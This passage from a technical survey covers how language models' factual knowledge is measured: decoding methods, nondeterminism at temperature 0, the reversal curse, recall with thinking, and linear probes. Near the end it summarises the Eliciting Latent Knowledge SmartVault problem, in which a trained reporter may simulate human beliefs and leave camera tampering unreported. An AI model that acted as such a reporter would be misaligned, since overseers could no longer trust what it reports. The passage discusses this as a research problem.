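Averages over many facts are much more stable than results for single facts. To check this, Calderon and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of answers from those they had collected and recalculated the share of facts that passed. With eight answers per question, the share stayed within about half a percentage point either way in 90 percent of the draws. This probably understates the noise a little, because a question answered correctly all eight times can never fail when its answers are redrawn. But most of the errors on single facts clearly cancel out across the 2,150 facts.

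A stable average can still be wrong. Suppose the model answered each of the 2,150 questions correctly 60 percent of the time. Its true success rate would be above one half on every question, yet in each run of the test it would pass on only about 59 percent of them, give or take two points. Repeating the whole test would not reveal the error, because about the same number of near misses would occur each time. Revealing it would require more answers per question.

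### Choosing one answer from many

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues compared several ways of choosing an answer. They asked three models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they took one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. They scored the greedy answer, a random sample, the most common answer and the answer the model gave the highest total probability. The results are in percent, and the last column shows how often at least one of the answers was right.

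| Model | Greedy | Random sample | Majority | Highest probability | Any right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22.1 | 16.4 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 44.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.8 | 12.3 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 38.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.7 | 11.3 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 49.8 |
| Average | 21.2 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 22.3 | 44.3 |

The choice of method changes which model looks most knowledgeable. Of the three models, Gemma does best with greedy decoding and worst with a random sample. It seems to spread its probability over more answers than the other two, which would also explain why it most often produces the right answer at least once in repeated runs. If a comparison used greedy decoding for one model and sampling for another, a difference in settings could therefore look like a difference in knowledge.

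Taking the majority or the most probable answer from 1,000 samples per question improves on greedy decoding by only about one point. For short answers like these, a single greedy answer takes little compute and is a fairly good guide to which answer the model is most likely to give. It gives little information about the less likely answers, which account for the 44.3 percent. Gekhman and colleagues note that some of those right answers may be guesses. They chose relations whose answers are hard to guess, but even an unlikely guess has a good chance of appearing in 1,000 attempts.

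Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked for right answers among the tokens a model ranks just below its top choice, without drawing any samples. In one example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to Olympia, the right answer. On questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B's top token matched the right answer 17.2 percent of the time, and one of its top five tokens matched it 57.9 percent of the time.

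That increase is hard to trust, because a token counts as a match if it shares any three consecutive characters with the answer. "Champion" would match "Olympia", since both contain "mpi". Oddly, on questions about well-known books, Llama 3 8B had a match among its top 100 tokens 67.8 percent of the time, but the much larger Llama 3 70B had one only 44.2 percent of the time. Tao and colleagues conclude that a larger model does not necessarily remember more, but chance matches among the 100 tokens could also account for part of the pattern.

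A change to the decoding rule provides better evidence. The prompt allowed the models to answer "unsure", and blocking the tokens for that reply forced them to say something else. On the best-known DBpedia subjects, this raised the share of correct answers from 11.2 to 23.0 percent for Llama 3 70B and from 9.8 to 13.6 percent for Llama 3 8B, counting complete answers rather than fragments. Part of the gain may again be guessing, because the block also forces answers to questions on which the model has no information, and many of the new answers will be wrong.

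### Why temperature 0 does not always repeat

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet the same prompt often gives different answers on repeated runs. This happens because computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

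Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the same prompt can produce different answers at temperature zero mainly because batch size varies. A batch is the group of requests that a server processes together, and the software adds numbers in whatever order is fastest for a batch of that size. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. A common explanation is instead that the many parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, but when the lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical to the last digit.

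The lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Both are true, but a strict grader with "Queens" as its reference answer would have marked the eight as wrong. When the lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same.

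Rounding can change the token that greedy decoding picks only when the top two candidates are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's top token at 32,640 positions when texts were run one at a time and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 positions, or 0.19 percent. At all 62, the gap between the two highest logits was below 0.05. If only two tokens are possible, a gap of 0.05 gives them probabilities of about 51 and 49 percent. In the example with logits of 2 and 1, rounding differences this small would not change the top token.

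The number format can also affect which token ranks first. That test used float16, a 16-bit format. Bfloat16, also 16-bit, rounds more coarsely, while the 32-bit float32 rounds much more finely. In a second test on a single type of chip, the top token changed at 320 positions in bfloat16, 45 in float16 and none in float32.

Small rates of change per token add up over a long answer. If each token had a 0.19 percent chance of changing, independently of the others, a five-token answer would change about 1 percent of the time and a 500-token answer about 61 percent of the time. Once one token differs, the text after it can differ too. Short factual answers should therefore be fairly stable, but the risk of change rises when the model generates reasoning before it answers.

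### From different text to different verdicts

Verma measured how often the text of greedy answers to mathematics problems changed when one part of the software changed. Rerunning Qwen3-8B with the same setup changed the text for fewer than 1 percent of prompts. Switching to another program for computing attention, the step in which the network combines information from different positions in the text, changed the answer text for 39 to 55 percent of prompts, depending on the model. Prefix caching, which reuses earlier calculations when prompts begin with the same text, changed it for 30 to 52 percent.

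Most of these changes do not affect whether the answer is right. Qwen's text differed between the two attention programs on 55.1 percent of 256 problems, but its accuracy was 90.2 percent with one and 92.6 percent with the other, a net difference of about six problems. As with rewording, average accuracy can stay similar even when some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

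In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same chips in bfloat16 and float16 and compared the results question by question. The greedy outputs differed on 49 to 100 percent of prompts. For Qwen2.5-3B, 19 percent of mathematics problems changed from right to wrong or the reverse. On programming tasks, the same model wrote identical code only 26.2 percent of the time, but the two versions both passed or both failed 97.6 percent of the time. How often the text changes is therefore a poor guide to how often correctness changes, so testers have to count the two separately.

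Accuracy varies most between runs when the model reasons at length and the test is small. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups that differed in chip type, number of chips and batch size. In bfloat16, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the model's standard deviation was about one point. Qwen2.5-7B, which writes much shorter answers, had a standard deviation of 1.7 points on AIME.

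These studies used mathematics and programming tasks, except for the Feynman prompt, which asks for facts. There is little direct evidence on how often batching changes whether a closed-book answer is marked correct. The near-tie result suggests that such changes are most likely when the model already gives competing answers similar probabilities. If a model gets a fact right in one greedy run and wrong in the next, sampling would probably also have shown that the answer was uncertain.

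### Making runs repeatable

Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws, makes sampling repeatable only if the probabilities stay the same. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes the seed, which controls the draws, from software that gives the same numerical results regardless of the batch. Such software is slower. In the test by Thinking Machines Lab, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better of two repeatable versions. Running everything in float32 is another option, but it takes roughly twice the memory and computation.

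Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained small models to widen the gap between their top two tokens. The share of mathematics answers that changed with the batch size fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. This remedy is doubtful for a test of knowledge because the training rewards a clear lead for whichever token is already ahead, whether it is right or wrong. It can therefore make a model look surer of an answer without teaching it anything.

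Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several times and reporting the average with error bars when testers have enough computing power, and using float32 when they rely on a single greedy run. Repeated sampling is better for judging single facts because it shows which ones are borderline. A repeatable greedy run gives the same result on a near tie every time, so testers can't see that it was a near tie.

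Testers who reach a model through a company's servers can rarely control the batch size or the number format, and sometimes not even the temperature. Some of the models Ling and colleagues studied had a fixed temperature, so they limited their temperature test to models with an adjustable setting and added an open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. A service may also accept a temperature but ignore it, so a tester who asks for greedy decoding may unknowingly get random samples. Testers can check for this by sending a question with many plausible answers 50 times at temperature 0 and 50 times at a high temperature. If the answers vary about as much in both sets, the setting probably has no effect, and the tester should treat every answer as a sample.

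## Why a stored fact is not always recalled

Calderon and colleagues argue that recall gets harder the more a question differs from the context, wording or order in which the model learned the fact.

The way models are trained may explain why they can recall a fact in one direction but not the other. Training makes each token more probable after the text that came before it. The sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" therefore trains the model to predict "Boardwalk" after a mention of Oasis, but does not directly train it to predict "Oasis" after a mention of the Boardwalk.

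### Experiments with invented facts

Outsiders don't know exactly what text companies have trained their large models on, so the early experiments used invented people. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on sentences about fictitious celebrities. Some sentences put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), and others put the description first. Each set had 30 facts, each paraphrased 30 ways in the original order. The researchers then asked new questions in both directions, using greedy decoding. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

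| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

Greedy decoding can hide a weak association, so Berglund and colleagues also measured probabilities for the facts that training had stated with the name first. Given the description, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set, so drawing more samples would not have helped. Neither more training data nor extra examples of other facts in both orders made a difference. GPT-4 easily reverses such a sentence when it appears in the prompt, so the problem lies in what models learn from training text rather than in their grasp of logic.

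The same paper's evidence about real people is weaker. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time. When Berglund and colleagues asked for the child in the resulting 1,573 pairs, GPT-4 succeeded 33 percent of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts was enough. But the questions differ in more than direction, because "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" uses a much less familiar name than "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" The pairs also included only those GPT-4 had already answered correctly in the easier direction.

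The order of the training text matters for ordinary questions too. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences giving details such as birth date and employer. Almost all the details were random, so a model could not infer one from another. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions about some of the people and tested them on questions about others.

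Allen-Zhu and Li report in a companion paper that the model answered 9.7 percent of the questions correctly when it was trained on one biography per person. When it was trained on five biographies per person, with the same facts in different wordings and the sentences shuffled, it answered 96.6 percent correctly. The model likely did worse with one biography because the employer always followed the same sentences, so it could learn to predict the employer from the whole passage instead of from the name, which is all a question supplies.

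Training on questions can partly replace varied text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions into the training from the start, the model scored over 85 percent even with one biography per person. This fits the hypothesis, since the training included text that looked like the later questions.

In the three years since these experiments, researchers have mostly looked for causes and remedies. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, attribute the curse partly to the training objective. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train a model on each text twice, once normally and once backwards, with names left intact. For the same amount of computation, their models did far better than ordinary ones on reversed questions. They argue that more data alone would not solve the problem, because even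 the whole internet mentions many facts too rarely. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, still use the invented biographies and treat varied text as essential for a model to learn facts rather than just memorise passages.

### How much frontier models store and recall

Real facts usually appear in many forms, so a model trained on the internet should do better than these experiments suggest. WikiProfile measures how much of the problem remains. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes either of two priming questions, and as known if it passes all four direct and reverse questions. The table gives percentages of all facts, and its last three columns divide up the encoded facts.

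| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

When answering without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro fails to recall 26 percent of all the facts even though it has encoded them, and GPT-5 fails to recall 34 percent. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for such models is now recall rather than storage.

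Among the facts that Gemma 3 models have encoded, the share known without thinking rises greatly with model size, from 6 percent in the 1B model to 24 percent in the 4B, 37 percent in the 12B and 47 percent in the 27B. The paper nevertheless says that larger models store more without necessarily recalling better, because recall failures make up a larger share of all the facts tested in the 27B model than in the 1B. But a model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded, and the 27B model has encoded more of them.

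A more serious objection concerns the two rules. Passing either of two questions is much easier than passing all of four, so the rules create a gap even if priming makes no difference. Suppose a model passes any question, with or without priming, with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. Then

encoded = 1 − 0.1² = 0.99

known = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

This hypothetical model has no special difficulty with recall, but it would still appear to store 99 percent of the facts and know only 66 percent. GPT-5's figures are similar, at 95 and 62 percent.

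A model that passes one question about a fact will probably pass others, so independence is an extreme assumption. At the opposite extreme, a model would pass either every question about a fact or none, and there would be no gap. The error breakdown in Calderon and colleagues' paper suggests roughly where GPT-5 falls between these extremes. GPT-5 passes both direct questions on about 79 percent of all facts and both reverse questions on about 71 percent. If these successes were independent, it would pass all four questions on 56 percent of facts, but it passes them on 62 percent. The link between the two directions is therefore fairly weak, and requiring both lowers the score considerably.

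The comparison is fairer when limited to direct questions, because they ask for the same answer as the priming questions. The gap then falls by about half, from 33 points to 16 for GPT-5 and from 26 to 13 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Even this comparison is unbalanced, because a model has to pass only one of the two priming questions but both of the direct ones. GPT-5 fails at least one direct question on 17 percent of the facts it has encoded. If the two direct questions are equally hard, which is consistent with the tests of wording, it fails each one on between 8.5 and 17 percent of those facts. The imaginary model with no recall problem would fail each direct question on 10 percent of its encoded facts, which is within that range.

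Raising the threshold to 0.99 does not remove the difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro still encodes nearly all the facts and directly recalls about 53 percent. But a model with an 85 percent chance of passing each question independently would pass all four of a set of four about 52 percent of the time, and at least one of a set of two about 98 percent of the time. A cleaner test would compare the success rates on individual priming questions with those on individual direct questions.

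The experiments with invented people are good evidence that a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. How often this happens in frontier models is much less certain. The failure rate of "a quarter to a third" comes from a demanding test of four questions, and someone who asks one direct question will see fewer failures.

Priming may also help a model guess. For example, the opening of an article on a Scottish band formed in Glasgow in 1985 narrows down the possible names, places and dates. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers, such as "South Africa" after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg", and their checks removed almost two thirds of some 34,000 candidates. Gemma 3 1B passed a priming question on only 14 percent of the facts, which also suggests that most answers were hard to guess. A stronger model could make better guesses from the same text, though,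 because it knows more about bands and Glasgow. Testing models on articles about events that happened after their training would show how often the opening alone is enough to guess the answer.

Under the hypothesis that recall depends on resemblance to the training text, questions that use the article's wording should be easier than conversational ones, but on average they were not. For these models, resemblance in the surrounding context and the order of the names seems to matter more than in the exact phrasing.

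### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth, using page views as a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text. The recall columns in the table give the percentage of encoded facts that the model recalled without thinking.

| Model | Encoded, popular | Encoded, rare | Recalled, popular | Recalled, rare |
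|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.4 | 90.7 | 77.8 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.1 | 91.8 | 78.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.8 | 96.0 | 79.1 | 53.3 |

In these models, rarity lowers encoding by 3 to 8 points and recall by 20 to 26 points. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models store most rare facts but have trouble recalling them. Earlier researchers usually blamed such failures on a lack of capacity to store the facts.

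This comparison doesn't answer the objection about the rules, because the rules alone can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model passes each question independently with a probability of 0.94 for popular facts and 0.85 for rare ones, whether or not it gets priming. It would count as encoding 99.6 percent of the popular facts and 97.8 percent of the rare ones, a gap of under two points, but as knowing 78 and 52 percent, a gap of 26 points. The lenient rule for encoding shrinks the original nine-point difference by pushing both scores close to 100 percent, and the strict rule for knowing magnifies it.

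In GPT-5, rarity appears to affect encoding more than recall if we count failures instead of successes. The model fails to encode 1.6 percent of popular facts and 9.3 percent of rare ones, nearly six times as many. Its recall failures about double, from 22 percent of encoded popular facts to 47 percent of encoded rare ones. The smaller Gemma models, whose encoding rates are further from 100 percent, show large gaps between popular and rare facts in both encoding and recall. For Gemma 3 12B, rarity lowers encoding by 24.6 percentage points and recall by 22.5.

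Rare facts are clearly harder for these models to recall. The cause could still be weak storage, where the association is just strong enough for a model to complete a familiar passage but too weak for it to answer four different questions.

### Reversed questions and multiple choice

The reversal curse is much milder in frontier models than in the 2023 experiments, probably because most real facts appear somewhere in both orders. The next table gives the percentage of encoded facts on which a model passed both wordings without thinking.

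| Model | Direct | Reverse | Direct, multiple choice | Reverse, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 81.2 | 97.4 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5 | 83.0 | 74.0 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 85.1 | 92.0 |

Reversed questions were harder for all 13 models when they had to produce the answer themselves, although the difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash was only 1.5 points. Restricting the comparison to encoded facts could favour direct questions, because they share their answers with the priming questions. Calderon and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on all facts, and separately for each type of answer, such as people and places, and found the same pattern.

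When given four options to choose from, nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones. Three more scored within four points of their result on direct questions, and only the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, did clearly worse. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer to a reversed question.

The evidence does not establish that conclusion, because multiple choice lets a model turn a reversed question into a direct one. When asked which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, the model can take the option "Love and Money", recall that band's bassist and check whether his name matches the one in the question. This requires only the link from the band to the bassist, which the model learns from the article, so a model with no link from Paterson to the band could still choose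 correctly.

The wrong options may also be easier to reject in reversed questions. In this example, one wrong option is Friends Again, which the question rules out. The direct version asks for the bassist, and two of its wrong options are James Grant and Stuart Kerr, who were both in the band. One example cannot show how common this is, but GPT-4.1 did no better on direct questions with options than without them, so something makes those options hard to choose between.

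### Whether thinking retrieves or infers

Thinking helps models recall facts even when the question needs no reasoning. Models trained to think recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but did not recall without thinking. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 27B, which lacked this training and were only instructed to reason step by step, recovered about a third and a fifth of such facts, respectively.

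Thinking added the most percentage points where recall was weakest. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which shrank the gap between them from nine points to two. In both cases, it recovered a little over 70 percent of the failures. Reversed questions gained more because there were more failures to recover, and thinking seems to work about equally well on both kinds.

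Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. Thinking recovered only 5 to 20 percent of the facts a model had not encoded, and the WikiProfile questions don't require several steps. Models trained to think also became more consistently correct, which would not happen if thinking only made the answers more varied.

The contrast between encoded and unencoded facts is weaker evidence than it seems. A model has already produced an encoded fact in some context, so that fact probably starts closer to the pass mark. Thinking also involves eight new answers to each question, so facts that narrowly failed before may pass by chance. And a model that has encoded one fact about a band has probably encoded others from which it could infer the answer, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge.

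*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of thinking more directly. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with thinking on or off, and sampled up to 100 answers per question. With thinking on, the models were more likely to give at least one right answer, whatever the number of attempts. The gain was no larger on questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps than on simple ones, although there were too few of these complex questions for a precise comparison.

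Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, to separate the effect of the thinking's content from that of the extra computation. The table gives the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash in percent.

| Condition | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Normal thinking | 27.9 | 56.9 |

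The meaningless text produced more than three quarters of the gain in accuracy. Part of this could come from having thinking switched on, but repeating "Let me think." worked better than writing it once, so the length also matters. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so extra tokens allow more computation before the answer. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit increased with filler length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

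Filler never matched real thinking over many attempts, so the content of the thinking must also help. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts mentioned in the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as a list. Even with thinking off, the model did considerably better with this list than with filler of the same length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking with a list of facts worked as well as keeping the full text.

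In one case, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal, but correctly named Birendra once it had a list of the first nine. This could be retrieval, if the names usually appear in that order in the training text and each one prompts the next. It could also be inference, if the model picks a king who is missing from the list. Retrieval and inference are just as hard to separate when a question reverses a learned fact. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model's thinking often includes a list of candidate answers, so a model asked who first played at the Boardwalk might list Manchester bands and recall where each one first played. It would retrieve each fact in the direction it learned, then infer the answer to the reversed question.

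The facts a model generates while thinking can be wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4 percent of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was correct, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts with correct facts would raise accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent. They checked the facts using a model with web search, so this measures what better thinking could achieve, not what the model can do alone.

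Developers can also train models to think in ways that help recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling reasoning models to think step by step improved their recall but not their mathematics. This suggests that their usual thinking suits recall less well than mathematics. Reinforcement learning on trivia questions from TriviaQA then raised accuracy by 9.9 percent on that dataset and by 4.2 percent on Natural Questions, but by only 0.6 percent on SimpleQA, which has harder questions.

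Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, train a model to recall related facts as a separate step. The model receives a question with up to ten facts from a database, none of which contains the answer, and learns to add the missing facts. A second model with fixed parameters answers from the combined list, and the first is rewarded if the answer is right. The first model then learns to answer by itself. With this training, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on three sets of multi-step questions rose from 24.4 to 33.1 percent. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 28.0 percent.

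On TriviaQA, which was not used in training, the same model improved from 51.6 to 59.5 percent. Qwen3-8B, which already has a thinking mode, improved much less over its normal thinking, from 60.1 to 62.3 percent. A judge model classified more than half of the added facts as ones that direct prompting had failed to produce. This is some evidence of better recall, but the reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess in the added facts is rewarded as much as a stored fact.

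## Reading knowledge from inside the model

The hidden states that lead up to an answer may contain information that the answer leaves out. A tester with access to the model's parameters can use a small classifier to look for this information instead of relying on the model's answers.

### The latent-knowledge problem

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, used an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, to illustrate the general problem. The SmartVault protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. But a video can look good because someone has tampered with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the AI must represent the tampering internally, even though people can't see it in the video. The problem is how to train the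 AI to report the tampering.

An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that reads the AI's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple scenes that they can judge, and hope that it will also answer honestly about scenes they cannot. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could do well in this training: a direct translator, which puts what the AI has worked out into human terms, and a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers in every scene that people judge correctly, so training on those scenes favours neither. When people mislabel a scene, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces their mistake.

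Questions about facts are an easier case, because a tester can look up the answer, such as where Oasis first played. Reading a model's internal states is attractive here when its answers change with the wording. If the model names the Boardwalk under one wording and another venue under a second, a reliable reading could show which venue, if either, it has stored.

Instability also makes it harder to say what the reading should find. In the SmartVault story, the AI has already worked out what happened and only has to report it. A model that gives Microsoft a probability of 11 percent as the developer of DirectX, whatever the wording, may contain no such definite answer. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) points out that there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know. Each wording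 also produces its own hidden states, so a reading of those states can change with the wording.

### How a probe works

To build a probe, a tester runs many labelled statements through the model, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true), and records the hidden state at the last token of each. In Llama 3.1 8B, this is a list of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

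score = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the numbers in the hidden state. Training adjusts the probe's weights until true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0, and leaves the model unchanged. Researchers often call this list of weights a truth direction. They then test the probe on new statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on 1,116 statements about cities and tested it on another 478.

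The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

Comparing a probe with a model's yes-or-no answers can make a badly placed cutoff between true and false look like hidden knowledge. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that the same model can answer "yes" to everything or "no" to everything, depending on how the prompt is worded, while its output probabilities still rank true statements above false ones. Moving the cutoff on those probabilities recovered most of the probe's apparent advantage. The probe's remaining advantage over the output probabilities was between 0.008 and 0.076 in AUC, which does not depend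 on the cutoff.

### Hidden knowledge in three models

*Inside-Out* avoids the cutoff problem because its score *K* depends only on how the answers rank. Gekhman and colleagues calculated *K* for Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using the same set of about 1,700 questions and 1,000 samples per question as in their comparison of decoding methods. They dropped the roughly 8 percent of questions where every sample was right, since these had no wrong answers to compare.

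The three external scorers use only the model's output probabilities. The first is the probability of the answer, and the second is that probability corrected for length. The third, P(True), is the probability that the model answers "True" when shown a question with a candidate answer and asked whether the answer is correct.

The internal scorer was a linear probe that read the hidden state after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on separate questions, mostly ones the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. They used the greedy answer as the correct example and sampled at a high temperature until they got a wrong one. They reasoned that the hidden state can show whether an answer is right only if the model knows the fact, so labels for unknown facts would train the probe to detect something other than correctness.

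The probe had a higher average *K* than every external scorer for all three models and all four types of question. It beat the best external scorer by 40 percent on average, by 57 percent for Gemma and by only 14 percent for Llama. These are relative differences, so a rise in *K* from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40 percent. The average does not mean that the models store 40 percent more facts than they express.

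P(True) was the best external scorer throughout, and it is the reason for Llama's small gap. It is also the fairest comparison with the probe, because both judge an answer the model has just read, while the probability of an answer measures how likely the model is to produce it. The probe's results and the model's own answers therefore differ partly because recognising an answer is different from recalling it.

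One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives Gemma's scores for six candidate answers.

| Answer | Probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
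| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | **0.375** | **0.625** | **1** |

Gemma would answer "BMW" about three times out of four, yet the probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. The probe's scores are less impressive than its *K*, because a cutoff of 0.5 would reject all six answers and "Volvo" scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group".

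In 1,000 samples, Gemma sometimes produced "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses". On 56 percent of questions, averaged over the three models, none of the samples was correct. When Gekhman and colleagues manually added the reference answer to the samples for these questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer on 9 percent of all questions. They conclude that a model can know an answer perfectly but practically never generate it.

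Chance could explain some of these cases. With 20 different wrong candidates, a random ranking would put the right answer first about 5 percent of the time, or in just under 3 percent of all questions. A bigger worry is that the probe, which was trained to rank greedy answers above high-temperature ones, could have learned to rank real-looking names higher. The right answer came from Wikidata and so names a real person or company, whereas some of the sampled names may be garbled or invented. A tester could check for this by adding the right answer from a different question of the same type to the list and counting how often the probe ranks it first.

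The probe also helped slightly in picking answers. Taking the candidate with the highest probe score from the 1,000 samples gave an average accuracy of 23.7 percent, 2.5 points more than greedy decoding and 1.4 more than taking the most probable answer. If the reference answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have been 32.0 percent. Gemma had the largest gap in *K* but gained the least, only half a point over taking its most probable answer, so a large gap in *K* is a poor guide to how many more questions a model could get right.

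All of these results come from a single wording of each question. When the right answer ranks low in the outputs, the cause could be how the model generates answers or how the question was worded. Gemma might well have said "Volvo" if the question had mentioned a bus, although that would also have given it a clue.

### Hidden knowledge or the wrong prompt

Calderon and colleagues suggest that what looks like hidden knowledge may be facts the model could recall with the right prompt. Their main evidence is the gap between what models encode and what they recall. But they did not examine internal states, Gekhman and colleagues did not vary the wording, and the two studies share no models.

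If Calderon and colleagues are right, much of the hidden knowledge disappears even under the definition in *Inside-Out*, which requires the internal scorer to beat every possible external one. An external scorer may use any of the model's output probabilities, including those for a new question, as P(True) does. A scorer that first reworded the original question to improve it would also qualify. *Inside-Out* tested three external scorers with one wording each, and a better one may exist, so the 40 percent gap may be too large.

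An experiment could separate the two explanations by using one open model, such as Gemma 3 27B, and one set of facts. The tester would first find the facts for which the probe ranks the right answer first but the model's outputs do not. The tester would then ask the model about those facts in many wordings, with thinking enabled, and after the opening of a relevant article. These prompts would have to be chosen using other facts, so that they aren't tuned to the answers. The tester would also try the same prompts on facts that both the probe and the outputs get wrong, to see how many successes come from extra attempts and clues alone.

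If the problem is the prompt, the new prompts should recover most facts in the first group and far fewer in the comparison group. If the knowledge is hidden in a stronger sense, many facts should remain unrecovered under every prompt, while the probe still ranks the right answer first for each wording. The probe's ranking might also change with the wording, as the answers do, in which case it would be no better evidence of a settled fact than the answers are.

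### Contrast-consistent search

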